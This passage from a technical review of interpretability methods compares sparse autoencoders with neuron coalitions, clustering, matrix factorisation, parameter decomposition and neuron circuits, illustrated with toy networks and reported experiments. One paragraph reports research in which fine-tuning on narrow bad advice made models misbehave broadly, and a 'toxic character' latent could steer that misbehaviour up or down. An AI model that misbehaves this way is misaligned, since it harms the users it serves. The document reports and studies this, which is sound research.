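Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data vector had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 random directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The test shows that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well while missing most of the true features. The artificial features were random and independent, so real ones might be easier or harder to find.

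They then compared ordinary SAEs on real language models with versions that had partly random weights. Some versions had a decoder or an encoder fixed at its random starting values. In others, each decoder direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
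| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are a serious problem for the benchmarks, because an SAE can apparently pass them without learning much about the model's own directions. They are weaker evidence that trained SAEs have learned nothing, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a true feature, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in Gemma-2-2B. Versions with a fixed encoder or decoder could also learn through the half that was still trained.

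Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) reached a result more favourable to SAEs in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, presented at the language-technology conference EACL. For each of several concepts, they took the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured how many of these units all the concepts shared. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in the original model (Gemma-2-2B) and 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents. They also measured how much a unit's activations differed between concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a dataset with fourteen topics, the average was 0.41 in the model, 0.62 in the smaller SAE and 0.68 in an SAE with 65,000 latents.

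Two details limit what this shows about coalitions. The "neurons" in the original model are entries of the hidden vector, not neurons inside an MLP, so the SAE was compared with a weaker baseline than coalitions would be. The scale also gives a unit the maximum score whenever all its activations belong to a single concept. A latent active only a few times can achieve this by chance, so the scale favours sparse units.

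Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to erase one concept while leaving others intact. The SAE did better than the original model in 38 of 40 comparisons when they suppressed units in proportion to how typical an activation was of the concept, but in only 19 of 40 when they set the units to zero. The advantage of SAE latents therefore depended on graded suppression, and coalitions might also benefit from something gentler than complete ablation.

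### Practical uses

The best-known negative result came from Google DeepMind. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that a linear classifier on the model's own activations detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers on SAE latents, especially for kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Later that year, however, Google DeepMind released a new collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, which Ma and colleagues used in their experiments.

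SAEs have been more useful when researchers didn't know in advance what to look for. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that behaved badly in many situations after training on bad advice in one narrow area. They used an SAE to find a latent associated with toxic characters. Steering the models along this latent's direction could produce or reduce the bad behaviour.

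These results are compatible. If we already have labelled examples of a concept, we can train a classifier directly, and an SAE may only lose information. An SAE is more valuable for suggesting concepts that nobody has labelled. For the same reason, matching coalitions with known search statistics does little to test whether the coalition method can discover something new.

### A fair head-to-head test

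We can't tell from existing results which method is better, since they come from different models, layers and tasks. A direct comparison could start with one of the fine-tuned rerankers and a single MLP layer. The coalitions describe only what fine-tuning added, so the SAE should learn from the changes that fine-tuning made to the same neurons' activations. Both methods should use the same queries and documents. PAS has access to the relevance score, so the analyst should also be able to use that score to choose among the SAE's latents. The analyst should then test both methods on queries that neither has seen.

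The payoff should be the reranker's final output, since a linear score taken directly after the layer can't show any interaction between its neurons. The comparison would then need several tests, because any single one could favour one method:

1. **Known features.** Build small networks in which some features share neurons and others depend on separate groups whose members are all necessary. Count how many of each kind the methods recover.
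2. **Prediction.** Give each method the same number of units, such as 10, 50 or 500, and measure how well they predict query coverage on new documents.
3. **Controlled edits.** Edit a document to lower only its query coverage, as described earlier. Copy the resulting change in one latent or one coalition into a run on the original document, and see whether the score moves as it should. Keep the total change to the MLP's output equal for both methods.
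4. **Repetition.** Run both methods again with new seeds, match the units from the two runs, and check whether matched units have the same effect under controlled edits. This puts directions and sets of neurons on a common scale.

Each test should include random groups, the individual neurons with the largest effects, and an SAE with a random decoder. If the random decoder did as well as the trained one, learning the dictionary would have added nothing.

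The comparison could also include a combination of the two methods, which would train an SAE, measure the interactions among its latents and look for stable groups of latents instead of neurons. Two latents can use the same neuron, so these groups could overlap in the neurons they involve even if each latent belonged to only one group. The small residuals in later layers suggest that there might be few such groups there, so it would be better to try this in earlier layers and on combinations of steering directions, where latents interact more strongly.

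## Coalitions compared with clustering, matrix factorisation and weight decomposition

Sparse autoencoders describe activations in terms of new directions, while other methods group the network's own neurons or split up its weights.

Most of these methods work from activations, so we need to specify when each neuron in the four-neuron network is active. Suppose the network checks documents against a two-word query. Neuron A has an activation of 1 when the document contains the first word, and B when it contains the second. C and D both have an activation of 1 when the document is in English. Otherwise, each neuron's activation is 0. Each of the three properties holds for half the documents, independently of the others. The next layer uses AND(A,B) to detect documents with both words and OR(C,D) to detect English. If we score each detector only on the documents it should respond to, v is still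 AND(A,B) + OR(C,D).

### Clustering

K-means starts with a fixed number of cluster centres. It assigns each neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its neurons, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. C and D always have the same activation, and every other pair has a correlation of zero, so the best division into three clusters is {C,D}, {A} and {B}. Hierarchical clustering gives the same result.

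Grouping by synergy gives {A,B}, {C} and {D} instead, because A and B have an interaction of +1 and C and D have −1. Both groupings are correct, since clustering joins neurons that carry the same information and synergy joins neurons that contribute more together than separately. The clusters are better for listing the layer's features, because the synergy partition lists English twice, once for each neuron that carries it. We need the synergy to learn how the network recognises documents with both words. The low synergy scores of the clusters that Chowdhury and colleagues tested are therefore not evidence that those clusters miss features.

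We get a different result if we cluster neurons by their effects instead of their activations. A and B each have a Shapley value of 0.5 on documents with both words and 0 on the rest, while C and D each have 0.5 on English documents. Clustering these values gives {A,B} and {C,D}, the pairs we built. Shilov and colleagues used similar clustering to find their six "an" neurons.

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, developed a more elaborate method for image classifiers. It works backwards from the output neuron for a class:

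1. Find the 50 image patches that excite the neuron most.
2. Use gradients to select the 16 neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to its activation on those patches.
3. Find the top 50 patches for each selected neuron and sort them into clusters, since a polysemantic neuron may respond to several things.
4. Group the neurons whose patch clusters resemble each other. A neuron with several clusters can belong to several groups.
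5. Repeat the process for earlier layers.

In one layer of GoogLeNet, masking the selected neurons reduced accuracy to nearly zero, while masking the same number of random neurons had little effect. This supports the selection in step 2 but doesn't test the groups. Better evidence for the groups comes from photographs that another network, ResNet50, wrongly classified as bees. Two groups in a late layer seemed to represent pink petals and green backgrounds. Masking them changed the predictions from "bee" to something else, while masking random neurons changed very little.

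Cao and colleagues estimate whether an image contains a group's feature by taking the geometric mean of the member neurons' activations, each relative to that neuron's maximum. This mean is close to zero if any member is inactive, so one polysemantic neuron that fires for an unrelated reason can't produce a high score on its own. Chowdhury and colleagues use a plain average, which would still rise in that case.

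In the four-neuron example, this method would group C with D because the same documents activate both. A and B would stay in separate groups, but both would be linked to the detector for documents containing both words. The method therefore represents cooperation through links between layers rather than group membership.

### Community detection as a hedonic game

Another way to group neurons is to treat them as points in a graph, with a link of strength w(i,j) between neurons i and j, and look for communities with strong links inside them. Algorithms such as Louvain and Leiden search for a partition with a high total score. In the Constant Potts Model, one of the available scores, the total is

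P(π) = Σ(pairs i, j in the same group) [w(i,j) − α]

Here α sets the resolution, and a larger α favours smaller groups. Modularity, the best-known score, replaces α with the link strength expected between neurons i and j if links were random but each neuron kept its total link strength.

*From Leiden to Pleasure Island* (2025) rewrites the Constant Potts Model as a hedonic game. Each neuron's utility is the sum of w(i,j) − α over the other members of its group, which makes the game additively separable. P is the sum of the same terms over all pairs of neurons that share a group. When a neuron moves to another group, only the pairs that include it are affected, so P changes by exactly the neuron's gain in utility. Every move that benefits the moving neuron therefore raises P, and because there are finitely many partitions, these moves must eventually stop.

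They stop at a Nash-stable partition, in which no neuron can gain by moving alone. *Cooperative Game Theory Approaches for Network Partitioning* (2017) proves that every local maximum of P is Nash-stable in any additively separable game with symmetric values. The result also covers modularity.

Nash stability doesn't guarantee core stability. In the earlier chain, A and B score 2, B and C score 3, C and D score 2, and the other pairs score 0. Subtracting α = 1.5 gives 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5. Under the partition {A,B} and {C,D}, B gets 0.5 and would get 0 by joining C and D, and no other neuron can gain by moving alone either. But B and C would each get 1.5 if they formed their own coalition. An algorithm that moves one neuron at a time could therefore stop at {A,B} and {C,D}, although {B,C}, {A} and {D} is core-stable and has a higher total.

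Community detection can use any pair scores. These are its best partitions of the four-neuron network with α = 0.5 and three different choices of w:

| Link strength | A and B | C and D | Other pairs | Best partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of activations | 0 | 1 | 0 | {C,D}, {A}, {B} |
| Interaction | +1 | −1 | 0 | {A,B}, {C}, {D} |
| Interaction without its sign | 1 | 1 | 0 | {A,B}, {C,D} |

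Every row uses the same grouping rule, so the differences come only from the scores. An analyst who wanted both pairs could form groups without regard to sign, then use the signs to tell cooperation from duplication.

Under the definition in *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2010), how much a player gains from having another in its coalition can't depend on who else is there. So no single value of w(E,F) can describe the earlier three-neuron AND, where E and F interact only if G is intact.

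### Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation

A partition also prevents neurons from belonging to several features. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, avoid this by factorising a layer's activations:

G ≈ ZY

G has a row for each neuron and a column for each token. Each column of Z is a feature, with a weight for every neuron, and Y gives the strength of each feature at each token. The entries of Y can't be negative, so each token's activations are a sum of features, each present to some degree or absent. The weights in Z can have either sign, so a feature can raise some neurons' activations and lower others. Ordinary nonnegative factorisation requires nonnegative data, but gated MLP activations can be negative. Barez and colleagues warn that preprocessing the activations to make them nonnegative may distort their structure.

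The algorithm updates Z and Y in turn to reduce the reconstruction error and keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z. The resulting weighted groups can overlap. Multiplying a group's weights by W_down gives the direction that the group writes to the hidden vector.

In the four-neuron example, the sparsest exact factorisation with three features has one for A, one for B and one that weights C and D equally. Like clustering, it finds the information that C and D share but not the cooperation between A and B.

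Shafran and colleagues tested 100 to 400 features per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then wrote sentences that fitted the description and neutral sentences. In most layers, more than three quarters of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. The features detected concepts about as well as published SAEs. They did better than SAEs at steering text towards a concept, and often equalled or beat directions calculated from labelled examples.

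The published SAEs have many more features, and a random sample may include narrow ones that are hard to steer with. But the factorisation also beat an SAE with the same number of features, trained on the same data. Another language model gave the steering scores, and its ratings correlated at 0.8 with human ratings of 50 examples.

Overlapping groups can reveal which neurons related features share and which are specific to one feature. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying Sunday's own neurons raised the logit of "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered the other six. The separation was less clean for some days. For example, amplifying Thursday's own neurons raised "Thursday" by 4.5 but also raised "Wednesday" by 0.6.

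A partition could represent these pieces with one coalition for the core and one for each day's own neurons. Sunday would then consist of two coalitions, and the partition would not link them.

Shafran and colleagues used at most 500 features, a small number for a layer with 14,336 neurons. Barez and colleagues describe the method as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations, but note that systematic large-scale comparisons are still scarce.

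### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights, and aims for each input to need only a few of them. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, made every component as large as the whole network and used gradients to estimate which components mattered. It also required the analyst to guess in advance how many components each input would need.

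Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the components much smaller. Each one is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix, which reads one direction and writes one direction. (A neuron's column of W_down is such a piece, because it reads one activation.) Training works as follows:

1. For each input, a small network predicts the importance g of every component, from 0 to 1.
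2. The method multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1. A component with an importance of 1 stays intact, and one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount.
3. Training adjusts the components and predictions so that the weakened network still gives the original output.
4. A penalty on g pushes as many importances as possible towards zero.

In the four-neuron example, the weights from the neurons to the next layer can be split into two components. One connects A and B to the AND detector, and the other connects C and D to the OR detector. A document with both words needs the whole first component, so that component's importance is 1. An English document needs only half of the second, because C and D supply a total of 2 and the detector needs 1, so the second component's importance is 0.5. If each neuron had a separate component, the total importance would rise from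 1 to 2 for the first pair and from 0.5 to 1 for the second. The penalty therefore favours {A,B} and {C,D}.

The weights that feed the four neurons split into components differently. C and D respond to the same property, so one component can cover both, while A and B require one each. The two sets of weights combined show that C and D carry the same information and that A and B work together, but neither activation clusters nor a synergy partition shows both.

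We can state the training condition in terms of a value function. For a given input, let v(S) measure how closely the output with components S intact matches the original output. If N is the set of all components and K is the set of important ones, the condition is

v(S) ≈ v(N), for every S that contains K

The coalition method starts with neurons as players and measures how they interact. Parameter decomposition instead constructs the players, requiring that most of them make no difference on a given input once the important ones are present. This requirement doesn't share credit fairly. If C and D had separate components, C could be marked as important and D as unimportant, even though their Shapley values are equal. But the requirement does detect components that cancel out, because if removing either one alone changes the output and removing both doesn't, neither can count as unimportant.

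Random ablation may miss the few combinations of components that do serious damage, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) added a search for the most damaging ones during training. It decomposed the attention and MLP weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active components. On average, 205 of them mattered at each token. When allowed up to eight times as many components, the method used about the same number, whereas the transcoders tested used more latents as their dictionaries grew.

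The decomposition is still approximate. With only the important components, the model predicted text about as well as the original did 8–12% of the way through its training. The condition on v also fails for some coalitions. A 20-step search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant components produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original predictions, and a 320-step search produced 40.2.

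We can calculate the interaction between two components from one of the case studies. The prompt was "< u, v", and the original model gave the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one component lowered this to 0.158, removing the other lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The interaction is 0.547 − 0.158 − 0.243 + 0.046 = +0.19, which looks like synergy. But if we convert the probabilities to log-odds, the interaction is only −0.03. The two components contribute almost independently, and the apparent synergy comes from using probability as the payoff.

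In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied parameter decomposition to larger models, including Qwen-3-8B, but to only one weight matrix in each. Their method links every component to a feature in the activations, much as an SAE does, and trains the components to reproduce the matrix's own output. In one test, a language model had to find the odd one out among five text examples, four of which activated the same component. For Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their components and 20%, no better than chance, with components from the method of Bushnaq and colleagues.

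Cao, Pruinelli and Thai made this progress without requiring that unimportant components be removable in any combination. They dropped that requirement after finding that it had mixed or negative effects. The requirement is the part of parameter decomposition closest to a cooperative game, and nobody has yet shown that it works in a large model.

Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest decomposing only the changes made by fine-tuning. The rerankers in *Hedonic Neurons* would be good models to test this on, because the coalitions there also describe changes made by fine-tuning.

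### Circuits of single neurons

If small sets of neurons can explain a model's behaviour, there is less need to replace neurons with other units. Arora and colleagues found such sets, called circuits, by taking the neurons ranked highest by RelP, a method that treats the network as linear around a particular input. RelP holds attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed, then multiplies each neuron's gradient by the change in its activation between two inputs, such as a sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. It requires one backward pass. In the researchers' tests, the older method used ten and produced larger circuits.

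They judge a circuit C by two coalition values, with absent neurons at their means:

faithfulness = v(C) / v(N)

completeness = v(N without C) / v(N)

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. In the four-neuron network, {A,B,C} has a faithfulness of 1, but the remaining neuron, D, still earns one of the two points alone. Completeness is therefore 0.5, which shows that the circuit is missing a backup. A gradient ranking could easily overlook both C and D. When both are active, a small change in either has no effect on the OR detector, so each gets a score of zero.

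The main comparison used simple sentences to test verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs per task. Tests on two Gemma models and a ranking that didn't use matched pairs of sentences also supported the result. The result makes neurons reasonable players, at least for these tasks, but a circuit is a single set, so it doesn't show which of its members work together.

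Circuit tracing could make that question easier to answer. A circuit of 200 neurons contains 19,900 pairs, compared with 103 million in a whole layer of Llama. An experimenter could ablate every pair and measure the effect on the model's final output, without relying on the derivatives or layer-local score used in *Hedonic Neurons*.

The table compares coalitions with the alternatives:

| Method | Unit | Can units share neurons? | Use of ablation | Evidence on large models |
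|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic coalitions | Set of neurons in one layer | No | PAS estimates the effect of ablating pairs; OCA uses none | Unreplicated results on rerankers with about 7–8 billion parameters |
| Clustering and community detection | Set of neurons | Usually not | None with activations; needed for interaction scores | Neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B (Shilov and colleagues) |
| NeurFlow | Set of neurons, linked to sets in other layers | Yes | Tests the results | None; image classifiers only |
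| Semi-nonnegative factorisation | Weighted combination of neurons | Yes | None; steering tests the features | Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 400 features per layer |
| Parameter decomposition with random or worst-case ablation | Rank-one piece of a weight matrix | Yes | Training requires the output to survive many combinations | None; the attention and MLP weights of a 67-million-parameter model |
| Parameter decomposition tied to activations | Rank-one piece of a weight matrix | Yes | Removes inactive components, without training on other combinations | One matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters |
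| Neuron circuits | One set of neurons per task | Yes, across tasks | Tests the circuit and everything outside it | Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma models |
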